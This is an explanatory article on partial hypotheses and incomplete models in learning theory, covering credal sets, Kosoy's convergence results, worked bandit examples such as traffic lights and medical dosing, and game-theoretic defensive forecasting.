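# Incomplete Models and Partial Hypotheses in Reinforcement Learning

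## What a partial hypothesis is and why complete models fall short

A partial hypothesis is a description of an environment that restricts some of its features and leaves the others open. For example, "Tomorrow's temperature will lie within five degrees of today's" rules out many futures but assigns no probabilities to those that remain. A complete model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. Bayesian learning theory works mostly with complete models, and its guarantees are strong when one of the learner's models is true. When all of them are false, the learner can miss a simple regularity that always holds. Partial hypotheses let the learner express that regularity and learn it without modeling the rest of the environment.

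### Learning from complete models

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act in an environment over many rounds. In each round, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It tries to get a large total reward. The environment is a rule, unknown to the agent, that gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history of actions and observations. Forecasting is the special case without actions, where the definitions are easiest to understand. A forecaster is a rule that turns past observations into a probability forecast.

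A learner begins with a hypothesis class $\mathcal H$, the set of hypotheses it considers. For a Bayesian, every hypothesis is a complete model $\mu_i$ with a prior weight $w_i$, and the weights sum to one. After a string of observations $x$, the weight of $\mu_i$ becomes proportional to $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, where $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability $\mu_i$ assigns to $x$. The learner's forecast is the average of the models' forecasts under the current weights. It learns only by shifting weight toward models that assigned higher probability to what happened.

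In the realizable setting, the true environment is in the model class, and the Bayesian's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) calls this setting often unrealistic, because a forecaster is always more complex than the models it uses, so the environment would have to be simpler than the forecaster. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a clear case of this difficulty, in which an agent is part of the world and must rely on models that fit inside the environment they describe.

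In the unrealizable setting, the environment may be anything, so guarantees are relative to a benchmark. They bound the learner's regret, which is the gap between the benchmark's total reward (or loss) and the learner's own. In forecasting, the benchmark is usually the best model in the class, picked in hindsight, and the theory of expert advice extends this idea to arbitrary pools of predictors. Suppose the loss on each observation is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the forecaster gave it, so that losses are measured in bits. The Bayesian mixture gives every string $x$ a probability of at least $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, so its total loss exceeds that of $\mu_i$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits on every sequence.

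That sounds like plenty. A small example shows how little it can amount to.

### The copied bits

Bits arrive in pairs, each consisting of a free bit and a copied bit. The free bit is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of everything before it, and the copied bit always equals the free bit. So the pair 11 has probability 0.9, the pair 00 has probability 0.1, and mixed pairs never occur.

A Bayesian observing this sequence has two complete models, each with prior weight one half. Under the *independent* model, each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9. Under the *fair-copy* model, the free bit is a fair coin toss and the copied bit repeats it. Both models are false, because the independent model is right only about the free bit and the fair-copy model is right only about the copied bit.

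The independent model gives 11 a probability of 0.81, at a cost of $-\log_2 0.81 \approx 0.304$ bits, and gives 00 a probability of 0.01, at a cost of about 6.644 bits. Its average cost per pair is

$$0.9 \times 0.304 + 0.1 \times 6.644 \approx 0.938 .$$

The fair-copy model gives each of 11 and 00 a probability of one half, so its log loss is exactly 1 bit per pair. The independent model's average loss is 0.062 bits lower, and the posterior odds shift toward it by that much per pair on average. The shift is slow and noisy at first, since each 11 moves the odds 0.70 bits toward the independent model and each 00 moves them 5.64 bits back. After 1,000 pairs the expected lead is 62 bits with a standard deviation of about 60. After 10,000 pairs it is 620 bits with a standard deviation of about 190. By the law of large numbers the lead grows without limit, so the weight of the fair-copy model,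 the only one that contains the copying rule, goes to zero.

This Bayesian has seen ten thousand pairs without one exception to the rule. Yet when a free bit then comes up 0, it forecasts that the copied bit will be 1 with a probability of about 0.9.

| Model | Cost of free bit | Cost of copied bit | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| Fair-copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
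| Biased-copy (not in the class) | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |

The breakdown by bit explains the failure. The fair-copy model saves 0.469 bits on the copied bit and loses 0.531 on the free bit. Its copying rule is perfect, but it also falsely treats the free bits as fair coin tosses, and Bayes' rule weighs the model only as a whole. If 1s had made up less than about 89% of the free bits, the same Bayesian would have settled on the fair-copy model, even though that frequency has nothing to do with copying. The regret guarantee still holds. With prior weights of one half, the Bayesian's total loss stays within one bit of the better of its two models, but that model is a poor benchmark.

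### Whether a larger class repairs the failure

A Bayesian can respond by adding the missing model, in which the free bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and the copied bit repeats it. This biased-copy model has a loss of 0.469 bits per pair and soon receives almost all the posterior weight. Any model in the class can be corrected in a similar way, by keeping its forecasts for the free bits and predicting with certainty that the copied bits will match. Wherever the copying rule holds, the corrected model does at least as well as the original.

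For one rule, this requires few extra models. But with twenty rules about different features, any subset of which might hold, each original model needs about a million corrected versions. Every version still assigns particular probabilities to the free bits, even though the learner may have no information about them.

Solomonoff induction takes the Bayesian reply to its limit by mixing the outputs of all programs, giving a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$. The mixture is uncomputable, but it is a fair test of what complete models can do with unlimited resources. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) tests it on the hardest form of the copied-bits problem, in which the free bits may follow no computable law. Some programs halt or loop forever, so the raw mixture assigns some probability to the sequence stopping. If the forecasts are rescaled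 so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one, the forecast for the copied bit converges to the right answer. Without the rescaling, it fails to converge on some sequences of copied bits. The positive result covers any computable rule that, at each position, either predicts the next bit or abstains, provided that it is always right when it predicts.

Convergence can be slow, however. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) define the error $e$ on each copied bit as the probability that the rescaled mixture gives to the wrong value, and prove that for some sequences these errors have an infinite sum. On such a sequence, a forecaster that guesses by sampling from its own forecasts will, in expectation, get infinitely many copied bits wrong, though at an ever lower rate. By contrast, when a program of $k$ bits computes the whole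 sequence, the errors sum to at most about $k \ln 2$. For any exponent $\gamma > 1$, the sum of $e^\gamma$ over the copied bits is finite. For general rules, however, their bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the program that checks the rule, and it is unknown whether a polynomial bound holds.

A single computable model is easy to correct, as above, because its probabilities don't change. The universal mixture is harder to correct because it can only be approximated from below, and each time the approximation rises, an earlier correction may turn out to have put its weight in the wrong place. Bauwens and Kuznetsov add the qualification that the sequences with infinite total error have probability zero under every computable measure. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that a variant of the mixture also learns rules that fix only the probability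 of the next bit, rather than its value. The variant relies on an oracle that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Whether ordinary Solomonoff induction learns such rules remains open.

So whether a Bayesian learner fails as in the two-model example depends on which models are in its mixture. No actual learner can run the mixture that avoids this failure in general, and a learner with a modest class of models has no such protection.

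### Stating the rule by itself

The alternative is to state only that the copied bit equals the free bit. Many complete models are consistent with that statement, since the free bits could be fair or biased coin tosses, the binary digits of π, or the choices of a hostile opponent. The partial hypothesis is the set of all such models.

For a single pair one can write the set out. A probability distribution over the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 is a list of four numbers, and the copying rule forces the middle two to be zero:

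$$C = \{(1-t,\; 0,\; 0,\; t) : 0 \le t \le 1\}.$$

This is a line segment from "certainly 00" to "certainly 11". The true distribution is the point at $t = 0.9$, and the fair-copy model is the point at $t = 0.5$. The independent model, $(0.01, 0.09, 0.09, 0.81)$, lies off the segment because it assigns probability 0.18 to pairs that never occur.

The segment $C$ is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture $\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$ of any two of its distributions $p$ and $q$, for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Convexity is a natural requirement because an environment that could follow $p$ or $q$ could also follow one of them chosen at random. A *credal set* is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents what a hypothesis allows. "Closed" means that the set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. *On the Computational Tractability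 of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits Levi with the term and Walley with the general theory of imprecise probability around such sets.

Kosoy's *incomplete model* is the same idea applied to entire futures. Let $\mathcal O^\omega$ be the set of infinite observation sequences and $\mathcal P(\mathcal O^\omega)$ the set of probability measures on it. An incomplete model is a convex subset $M$ of $\mathcal P(\mathcal O^\omega)$, and an environment $\mu$ satisfies $M$ if $\mu \in M$. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the free and copied bits of pair $k$, the copying rule becomes

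$$M_{\text{copy}} = \{\mu : \mu(y_k = x_k \text{ for every } k) = 1\}.$$

Unlike $C$, this set also covers free bits that depend on the past in any way. A complete model is the case where $M$ has a single member, and total ignorance is the case where $M$ contains every measure. One environment can satisfy many incomplete models at once, so a learner with twenty true rules can hold each as a partial hypothesis without having to choose among them.

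An incomplete model attaches no weights to its members. Averaging the members of $M$ under any prior produces a single complete model. For example, if the weight is spread evenly over $t$ in the segment above, the forecast for a single pair is exactly that of the fair-copy model. Kosoy describes an incomplete model as a hybrid of probabilistic uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty (economists' term for uncertainty without probabilities). When there are actions to choose, the members of the set are environments. A common standard for the agent is then the maximin value, the highest expected reward it can guarantee whichever of those environments it is in.

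### Between realizable and unrealizable

Kosoy places this setting between the two classical ones. It is "partially realizable" because the true environment must satisfy some hypothesis in the class, and "partially unrealizable" because an adversary may choose which member of the set is the true one. The adversary is an imagined opponent who wants the learner to do badly, and it may even see the forecast before choosing.

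With copied bits, this adversary can wait for the forecast of the free bit and then pick whichever value the forecaster gave the lower probability. That probability is at most one half, so every forecaster loses at least one bit on every free bit. The adversary has no choice on the copied bit. A sensible guarantee should therefore concern only the rule, and Kosoy proved a guarantee of this kind. For any countable class of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge to every model in the class that the environment satisfies.

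Here that means the forecast probability of a match goes to 1, both for the next pair and for a pair any fixed distance ahead. The longer-range result matters because guarantees for the unrealizable setting usually cover only short-term forecasts, since there is too little data to test longer ones. The forum post *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* expresses the hope that an arbitrarily complex environment might still conform to some simple incomplete model, which an agent could learn quickly and use for long-term plans. The convergence theorem only partly fulfills this hope, because it gives no convergence rate and covers only forecasting.

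### History

The idea developed in 2017 on forums for AI alignment research. In January of that year, Vanessa Kosoy's *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* extended a method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences beyond logic. *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets* followed with the formal treatment that became the 2017 paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that paper in June 2018 in a post titled *New paper*. Also in 2018, Kosoy made incomplete models part of a wider research agenda on the theory of learning agents. Infra-Bayesianism, which extends the approach from forecasting to decisions, dates from 2020. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Kosoy trace it to Kosoy's "scattered posts about incomplete models", and they now recommend that newcomers start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of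 Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, then turned to bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options called arms, and gave each arm an unknown credal set of outcomes. In 2025, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, with Alexander Appel as first author, extended the method to more general decision problems, and *Ambiguous Online Learning*, as Kosoy summarizes it, let a learner predict several labels at once. In October 2026, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* examined how much computation such learning requires.

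## Worked examples of partial environment models

To write down a partial hypothesis, we sort the features of an environment into three groups: those the hypothesis fixes, those the learner must learn from data, and those the adversary controls. The copying rule was an easy case because it has no unknown parameters. Most realistic hypotheses have some, and the main modeling decision is which of them are stable enough to learn.

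### Restricting single observations

Suppose every observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the hypothesis allows only odd numbers. If $p_i$ is the probability of $i$, the allowed distributions are those with $p_1 + p_3 = 1$. They form a line segment from "certainly 1" to "certainly 3". The hypothesis fixes the parity of each observation, and the adversary chooses between 1 and 3. Kosoy uses this example in the 2017 paper to show that a partial hypothesis can predict one property of every observation, whereas the copying rule predicts only every second observation.

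Another example from that paper has three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, and requires each to have a probability of at least 0.1 whatever happened before. The number looks arbitrary, but it describes a noisy sensor. With probability 0.3 the sensor outputs a uniformly random reading, and otherwise it outputs the true state. If the true state is $i$ with probability $q_i$, the reading is $i$ with probability

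$$p_i = 0.7\,q_i + 0.3 \times \tfrac13 = 0.7\,q_i + 0.1 \ge 0.1 .$$

Conversely, if every $p_i$ is at least 0.1, then $q_i = (p_i - 0.1)/0.7$ is a valid distribution over true states. So the set contains exactly the distributions that such a sensor can produce. It is a triangle with corners $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$. The hypothesis fixes the sensor's noise. The adversary controls the process behind the sensor but cannot make any reading more than 80% likely.

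If the noise rate $\varepsilon$ is unknown, the learner can hold one hypothesis for each rational value of $\varepsilon$, where each hypothesis requires every probability to be at least $\varepsilon/3$. These hypotheses are nested sets, so a sensor with 30% noise also satisfies the hypothesis for 20% noise. Both hypotheses are true of that sensor, but the 30% one is more informative.

A hypothesis can also cap probabilities. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that the "smoothed adversary" of online learning theory is a credal set of this kind. The adversary may choose any distribution whose density relative to a fixed base measure is at most $1/\sigma$. With four outcomes, a uniform base measure and $\sigma = 1/2$, no outcome can have probability above one half. In smoothed online learning, the learner knows this set from the start.

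### A car and its driver

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, describes a learner that predicts the motion of a car without assuming anything about the driver. The physics and the car's design determine which positions, orientations and steering angles can follow a given history of motion. For example, a car at rest may stay at rest or pull away, but its acceleration is limited even if the driver floors the pedal. The learner has to discover these limits, and the driver may do anything within them.

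Observations can prove that a hypothesis allows too few outcomes, but never that it allows too many. For example, suppose a car's speed is a whole number of meters per second, and each second it can gain at most $a$ and lose at most $b$, both unknown. From speed $v$, the next speed lies between $v-b$ and $v+a$. If the learner sees speeds of 10, 12 and then 15, it knows that $a$ is at least 3. But it can never rule out $a = 5$, because the driver may not have pressed the pedal hard.

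The hypotheses here are sets of possible observations, without probabilities. A set of observations $S$ corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that give $S$ probability one. "The next number is odd" has this form, but the sensor hypothesis does not, since every reading remains possible. Kosoy leaves out probabilities because it is often unclear what they would mean when a process keeps changing, and even when their meaning is clear, they may be much harder to learn than a list of what is possible. For example, in a Python file that begins with `2=`, the next character has to be another equals sign, whereas `2==` may continue with `3` or `x` but not with `#`. A compression program could learn these rules without modeling what programmers tend to write.

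Many physical problems call for both single probability distributions and sets of distributions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Single distributions describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but describing the people around it requires sets of distributions, and those people may react to what the robot did last week. In the formal definition, an environment is consistent with a model if, after every history and every action, the distribution of the next observation lies in the set that the model assigns to that action. The distribution can be a different member of the set each time and can depend on the whole history. This dependence on history matters for another of the paper's examples, an automated stock portfolio, because some traders will study its past trades to profit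 at its expense.

### Traffic lights

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* contains an example small enough to solve by hand. A town has a road from a residential area A to the beach B, another from A to the cinema C, and a third from D to E that crosses both. Each crossing has a traffic light, which is red for drivers from D whenever it is green for drivers from A. Every day the city sets how long each light stays green and red for drivers from A, then counts the trips on each road.

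Let $g_B$ and $r_B$ be the green and red times for drivers from A at the beach junction, and $g_C$ and $r_C$ those at the cinema junction. A driver from A reaches the beach junction during red with probability $r_B/(g_B+r_B)$ and then waits $r_B/2$ on average, assuming that no queues form. Let $y_{AB}$, $y_{AC}$ and $y_{DE}$ be the numbers of trips, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward is minus the total waiting time:

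$$-\frac12\left(\frac{r_B^2\,y_{AB} + g_B^2\,y_{DE}}{g_B+r_B} + \frac{r_C^2\,y_{AC} + g_C^2\,y_{DE}}{g_C+r_C}\right).$$

The hypothesis is that the expected number of trips from D to E is a constant $\theta_{DE}$ and the expected total from A, to the beach and the cinema together, is a constant $\theta_A$. The learner has to find both constants. The adversary chooses the split between beach and cinema, because it depends on the weather, on what films are showing and even on the light settings, which residents know before they leave home. Drivers might all switch destinations when a red-light setting passes some threshold. The daily totals still average out to $\theta_A$, so the learner can estimate $\theta_A even though the split never stabilizes.

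Suppose that every light must last between 20 and 60 seconds, and that the learner has found $\theta_A = 0.9$ and $\theta_{DE} = 0.1$. The reward is linear in the trips, so only their expected values matter. The adversary sends all the traffic from A through the junction where those drivers wait longer, and the expected loss becomes

$$\frac12\left[0.9\,\max\!\left(\frac{r_B^2}{g_B+r_B},\, \frac{r_C^2}{g_C+r_C}\right) + 0.1\left(\frac{g_B^2}{g_B+r_B} + \frac{g_C^2}{g_C+r_C}\right)\right].$$

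Only the longer of the two waits for drivers from A counts, so nothing is gained by making the other one shorter. Once the city has chosen a limit for that wait, it has the same problem at both junctions, which is to delay drivers from D as little as possible within the limit. Both junctions therefore get the same setting, with red time $r$ and green time $g$, and the loss is

$$\frac{0.9\,r^2 + 0.2\,g^2}{2(r+g)} .$$

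This increases with $r$ throughout the allowed range, so the best red time is 20 seconds. Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives $g^2 + 40g - 1800 = 0$, so $g \approx 26.9$ seconds. The loss is about 5.38, compared with 5.5 if all the lights last 20 seconds.

That gain is small, but the guarantee has a much larger advantage over a plan that relies on a particular split. If the city is certain that everyone from A is going to the beach, its best plan is 20 seconds of red and 43.2 seconds of green at the beach junction, and 60 seconds of red and 20 seconds of green at the cinema junction.

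| Setting | Loss if all go to the beach | Loss if all go to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 20 red, 20 green at both junctions | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 20 red, 26.9 green at both junctions | 5.38 | 5.38 |
| Best plan if all go to the beach | 4.57 | 21.98 |

With equal settings the split makes no difference, so the city gets its guaranteed 5.38 on average whatever the residents do. The plan for the beach does 0.8 better on a beach day and more than 16 worse on a cinema day. The best green time is $20\left(\sqrt{1 + \theta_A/(2\theta_{DE})} - 1\right)$ seconds, as long as this value is between 20 and 60. The city needs to know only the ratio of the two constants to choose it.

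### A patient with an unpredictable symptom

Partial hypotheses can also fix conditional probabilities. In another example from Kosoy's thesis, a doctor chooses doses of several medicines each month for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. Clinical studies give the probability of A under treatment $x$ as $f(x) + \theta g(x)$, where $f$ and $g$ are known functions and $\theta$ depends on the patient. They give similar formulas for the probability of C in each of four cases: neither A nor B, only A, only B, or both. Symptom B depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands.

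The learner therefore has five numbers to estimate, one for A and four for C. A distribution over the eight combinations of symptoms has seven degrees of freedom, and for a given treatment these numbers determine five of them. The adversary controls the other two, the probabilities of B when A is present and when A is absent.

To show how the adversary uses them, we can assign invented numbers to one treatment. A has a probability of 0.4. C has a probability of 0.1 if neither A nor B is present, 0.3 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.1 with both. A and B each cost 1, and C, which is serious, costs 10. When A is absent, adding B raises the expected total cost from 1 to 6. When A is present, adding B lowers it from 4 to 3, because C becomes less likely. The worst case is therefore a patient who gets B exactly when A is absent, with an expected cost of $0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 6 = 5.2$.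 If the patient always had B, the expected cost would be 4.8, so the worst case is not the one with the most symptoms.

Conditional probabilities fit into a convex set because each is a linear condition on the eight numbers. "C has probability 0.1 given A and B" means

$$P(A, B, C) = 0.1 \times P(A, B).$$

If A and B never occur together, both sides are zero and the condition holds trivially. This happens in the worst case above, so the doctor never learns how likely C is when both are present. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* makes the general point that a learner does not need to learn about directions the adversary never uses.

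### Conditioning a set of measures

A forecaster also has to update its hypotheses as observations come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the standard rule, which is to condition each distribution in the set separately and drop those that gave the observation a probability of zero. Suppose a hypothesis says only that the second of two bits copies the first. The probability that the second bit is 1 can initially be anything from 0 to 1, but once the first bit turns out to be 1, every remaining distribution puts that probability at 1. If an observation contradicts the hypothesis, as a 2 does when only odd numbers are allowed, no distribution remains.

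The conditioned set is still convex, because mixing two conditioned members gives the same result as conditioning a mixture of the original two, with weights adjusted for how probable the observation was under each.

When the observations are continuous, such as exact temperatures, every single history may have a probability of zero. Each measure then determines its conditional probabilities only up to exceptions of probability zero, and the exceptions differ between members. Kosoy's 2017 paper therefore works with a *regular upper bound*, which assigns a set of measures to each history and has to meet three conditions:

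- Each set is convex.
- The sets have no sudden gaps: if histories converge, and measures taken from their sets converge too, then the limiting measure belongs to the set for the limiting history.
- If any member of the hypothesis is the true environment, then with probability one its conditional measure lies in the set for the history that occurs.

These conditions ensure that the sets are large enough, but they also allow sets that are too large. Assigning the set of all measures to every history meets all three conditions, but a forecast that converges to this set gives no information about the environment. If there are finitely many possible observations, the smallest choice is the conditioned set together with its limit points. Hypotheses like the copying rule fix how some observations depend on the past and leave the rest open. For these, a suitable bound keeps the rules for all future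 observations.

Conditioning can also make a hypothesis less informative. Before the doctor learns anything about this month's symptoms, the probability of A is exactly 0.4. Suppose the doctor then hears that B is present. If B occurs only with A, the probability of A becomes 1, and if B occurs only without A, it becomes 0. The hypothesis allows both cases and everything in between. Hearing that B is absent has the same effect, so the interval grows from a point to $[0,1]$ either way. Pedersen and Wheeler call this *dilation* in *Demystifying Dilation*, and define it as an interval widening whatever the result of the experiment. They note that knowing that the two events are independent is enough to prevent it.

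Dilation can cost an agent money. Suppose the doctor can pay 0.3 for a bet that pays 1 if A is present. Before the doctor hears about B, the bet has an expected profit of 0.1 under every member of the set. Afterward, its worst-case value is minus 0.3, so a doctor who looks only at the worst case refuses it, whatever the news is. The doctor can avoid this by choosing a complete plan in advance and sticking to it, because "buy the bet whatever happens with B" still has an expected profit of 0.1. The philosopher Bradley tests several precise definitions of "informed" and defends sets of probabilities against the charge that dilation makes beliefs less informed. That defense does not remove the difference between planning ahead and deciding again after the news.

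Another update rule is Dempster's rule, which *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) counts among the classical rules for credal sets. For this hypothesis, it amounts to keeping only the members that gave the observation the highest probability. Once B is known to be present, these are the members in which B was certain, so the probability of A stays at 0.4, whereas the earlier rule gives no information at all. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, find such conflicts common and conclude that choosing between rules takes judgment. The bandit examples avoid the problem because the city and the doctor choose before the day or the month begins and make no further decision until it ends.

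### Combining partial hypotheses

If an environment satisfies two partial hypotheses, it lies in the intersection of their sets. The intersection of two convex sets is convex, so it is also a partial hypothesis unless it is empty. For example, one hypothesis might be that only the odd numbers among 0, 1, 2 and 3 occur, and another that the expected value is 1.5. Many distributions satisfy each hypothesis alone, but together they require $p_1 + p_3 = 1$ and $p_1 + 3p_3 = 1.5$, so the only solution is $p_1 = 0.75$ and $p_3 = 0.25$. If the second hypothesis instead required every number to have a probability of at least 0.1, no distribution would satisfy both.

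Intersecting partial models can only improve the agent's guarantee, since the adversary has fewer choices. If the city also learns that, on average, at least two thirds of the trips from A go to the beach, the adversary can no longer send everyone to the cinema, and the two junctions should have different settings. The best plan keeps red at 20 seconds everywhere and sets green to 32.9 seconds at the beach junction and 20 at the cinema junction. The guaranteed loss falls from 5.38 to 5.29.

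The order of combining and conditioning hypotheses matters. Suppose one hypothesis assigns A a probability of 0.4 and another assigns B a probability of 0.8. Once B is known to be present, neither hypothesis alone constrains the probability of A. Together, they imply that the joint probability of A and B is between 0.2 and 0.4, so the probability of A given B is between 0.25 and 0.5. A forecaster that tracks the two hypotheses separately can miss this constraint. Kosoy's convergence theorem covers any countable class of hypotheses, so the forecaster's designer can add every finite intersection. Twenty hypotheses have about a million combinations, as many as with corrected complete models. The extra hypotheses are unnecessary when each rule already fixes the conditional probabilities that the forecaster will need, as the copying rule does.

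### What a convex set cannot express

Convexity rules out some natural claims. A convex set cannot express "the probability of heads is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4", because if it contains both ranges it also contains 1/2. It also cannot express the claim that a quantity has low variance, because a quantity that is certainly 0 or certainly 1 has no variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 1/4.

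Independence is a subtler case, which Cozman reviews in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*. Two bits that are certainly 0 are independent, and so are two bits that are certainly 1, but an even mixture of these cases makes the bits perfectly correlated. So no convex set can express that two bits are independent while leaving both of their probabilities unknown. If one of the probabilities is known, independence becomes a linear condition, which a convex set can express. For example, if $P(A) = 0.4$, independence from B means $P(A, B) = 0.4 \times P(B)$. Adding this condition to the doctor's hypothesis would prevent the dilation.

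A constant but unknown parameter raises the same problem. For example, a convex set might contain every coin whose fixed probability of heads is between 0.1 and 0.9. After a hundred heads, conditioning drops none of these coins, because even the one with a probability of 0.1 gave that sequence a positive probability. The forecast probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Because an agent learns by comparing hypotheses and does not narrow the set inside each one, the traffic example uses $\theta_A$ and $\theta_{DE}$ to distinguish separate hypotheses instead of letting them vary inside one large set.

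Kosoy's thesis notes that, for a single decision, the worst expected reward over a set is the same as over its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. Over many rounds, however, how the designer divides the possibilities into hypotheses matters a great deal. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each correct guess of a coin toss, and the probability of heads is either at most 1/4 in every round or at least 3/4 in every round. If one set covers both cases, the adversary can switch between them, and the agent can guarantee only 1/2 per round, by guessing at random. If each case is its own hypothesis, the agent can learn which one holds and earn at least 3/4 per round in the long run.

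## Forecasting as a betting game: game-theoretic probability and defensive forecasting

A partial hypothesis leaves many probabilities open, so it often doesn't assign the data a single probability. We can test it by betting instead. The copying rule, for instance, gives a gambler good reason to bet on every second bit but not on the others. If a gambler can get rich by betting on the rule at a forecaster's prices, the forecaster has failed to learn it. Defensive forecasting prevents this by working out how the gambler would bet at each possible price, then picking a price at which the gambler cannot win.

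### Betting at the forecaster's prices

The game comes from Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *Probability and Finance*, who rebuild probability theory on games instead of measures. They followed it with a second book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance*, in 2019. Shafer (2019), in *Q&A for Glenn Shafer*, describes the approach as a complement to established probability theory and sometimes an alternative. For binary outcomes, each round has three moves:

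1. The forecaster announces a probability $p_n$. This is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome $y_n$ is 1 and nothing if it is 0.
2. The gambler, whom Shafer and Vovk call Skeptic, buys $s_n$ tickets. A negative $s_n$ means selling.
3. Reality, the third player, reveals $y_n$.

The gambler starts with capital $K_0 = 1$, and its capital then follows the rule

$$K_n = K_{n-1} + s_n (y_n - p_n).$$

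It must choose its stakes so that its capital can never fall below zero, whatever the other players do.

In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville introduced the idea of testing forecasts by betting against them. If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, every bet has an expected profit of zero, and the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches $C$ times its starting value is at most $1/C$. A thousandfold gain is therefore strong evidence against the forecasts. Ville also proved a converse: for any event with probability below $\epsilon$ under a complete model, some betting strategy multiplies its capital by more than $1/\epsilon$ whenever the event happens. Every statistical test of a complete model can therefore be expressed as a betting strategy. Richard von Mises had earlier wanted to test only whether frequencies stay the same in selected subsequences, but Ville showed that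 this misses some regularities that probability theory predicts.

Shafer and Vovk turn this into the principle that no strategy can both be certain to avoid bankruptcy and have a reasonable chance of getting rich. The principle connects the mathematics to the world by giving a criterion for rejecting a set of prices. It is not a theorem, because "reasonable chance" has no definition.

The Bayesian with two false models, from the copied-bits example, fails this test badly. In the long run it prices every copied bit at about 0.9, even when the free bit was 0. A *copying gambler* can exploit this. It makes no forecast of the free bits and bets only on the copied ones. With capital $K$, it buys $K$ tickets on the copied bit if the free bit was 1, and sells $K$ tickets if the free bit was 0. Each 11 pair multiplies its capital by 1.1, and each 00 pair multiplies it by 1.9. Over a hundred pairs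 with ninety 11s and ten 00s, its capital grows from 1 to $1.1^{90} \times 1.9^{10}$, or about 3.3 million.

### Pricing only some quantities

In Shafer and Vovk's general game, the forecaster can be selective too, pricing only a few quantities. Hedging then gives bounds on the prices of the rest. The *upper price* of a payoff is the smallest starting capital that, with suitable trades, is guaranteed to cover the payoff. The *lower price* is the largest amount that someone owed the payoff can guarantee by trading.

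One of their examples is a stock that costs 8 dollars today and will cost either 5 or 10 dollars tomorrow. An option to buy fifty shares at 8 dollars is worth 100 dollars if the price rises and nothing if it falls. A trader with 60 dollars can match this payoff exactly by buying twenty shares and borrowing the rest of their cost. The shares gain 40 dollars or lose 60, so the trader ends with 100 dollars or nothing. The option therefore has an exact price of 60 dollars.

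Now suppose the stock may also stay at 8 dollars. The same trades still cover the option, with 60 dollars left over if the price does not move. No smaller starting sum is enough, so the upper price is 60 dollars. The lower price is zero, because if the price does not move, the option pays nothing and no trade in the stock makes money.

A credal set gives the same interval. The only given price implies that the stock's expected change is zero. If a rise of 2 dollars has probability $p$, a fall of 3 dollars must have probability $2p/3$. These probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so $p$ is at most 0.6, and the option's expected payoff, $100p$, lies between 0 and 60. With finitely many outcomes, the two intervals always agree, by the duality theorem of linear programming. The lower price is the worst-case expectation over the set, which is what a maximin agent maximizes.

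Data can refute such a hypothesis even though the hypothesis determines very little. Suppose the same three changes are possible every day, and a gambler with capital $K$ always holds $K/3$ shares. A fall wipes out the gambler's capital, and a rise multiplies it by $5/3$. After twenty consecutive rises, the gambler has about 27,000 times the starting capital, which is strong evidence against the hypothesis. If the price never moves, no gambler profits, and the data are entirely consistent with the hypothesis.

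Shafer and Vovk think that most science has this form, since it describes "islands of order in an unruly universe". When data contradict a model, they are willing to withdraw some of its prices, whereas a statistician committed to complete models would add detail. They also point out that a weather forecaster who announces a chance of rain every evening never constructs a complete model, which would have to include a forecast for every history that did not happen. The game requires only the forecasts actually made and their outcomes.

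### Finding a price at which the gambler cannot win

So far the forecaster's prices have come first. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, reverse the order. The gambler first announces a continuous function $S_n(p)$, which says how many tickets it will buy at each price $p$ from 0 to 1. The forecaster then picks a price $p_n$, reality reveals $y_n$, and the gambler's profit is

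$$S_n(p_n)\,(y_n - p_n).$$

Take a gambler that buys $0.8 - p$ tickets at price $p$. Its profit is $(0.8-p)(y-p)$:

| Price $p$ | Gambler's bet | Profit if $y = 1$ | Profit if $y = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | buys 0.3 tickets | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.8 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | sells 0.1 tickets | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | sells 0.2 tickets | 0 | 0.2 |

The gambler profits at any price below 0.8 if the event happens, and at any price above 0.8 if it does not. The only price at which the gambler cannot win is 0.8, so the forecaster chooses it.

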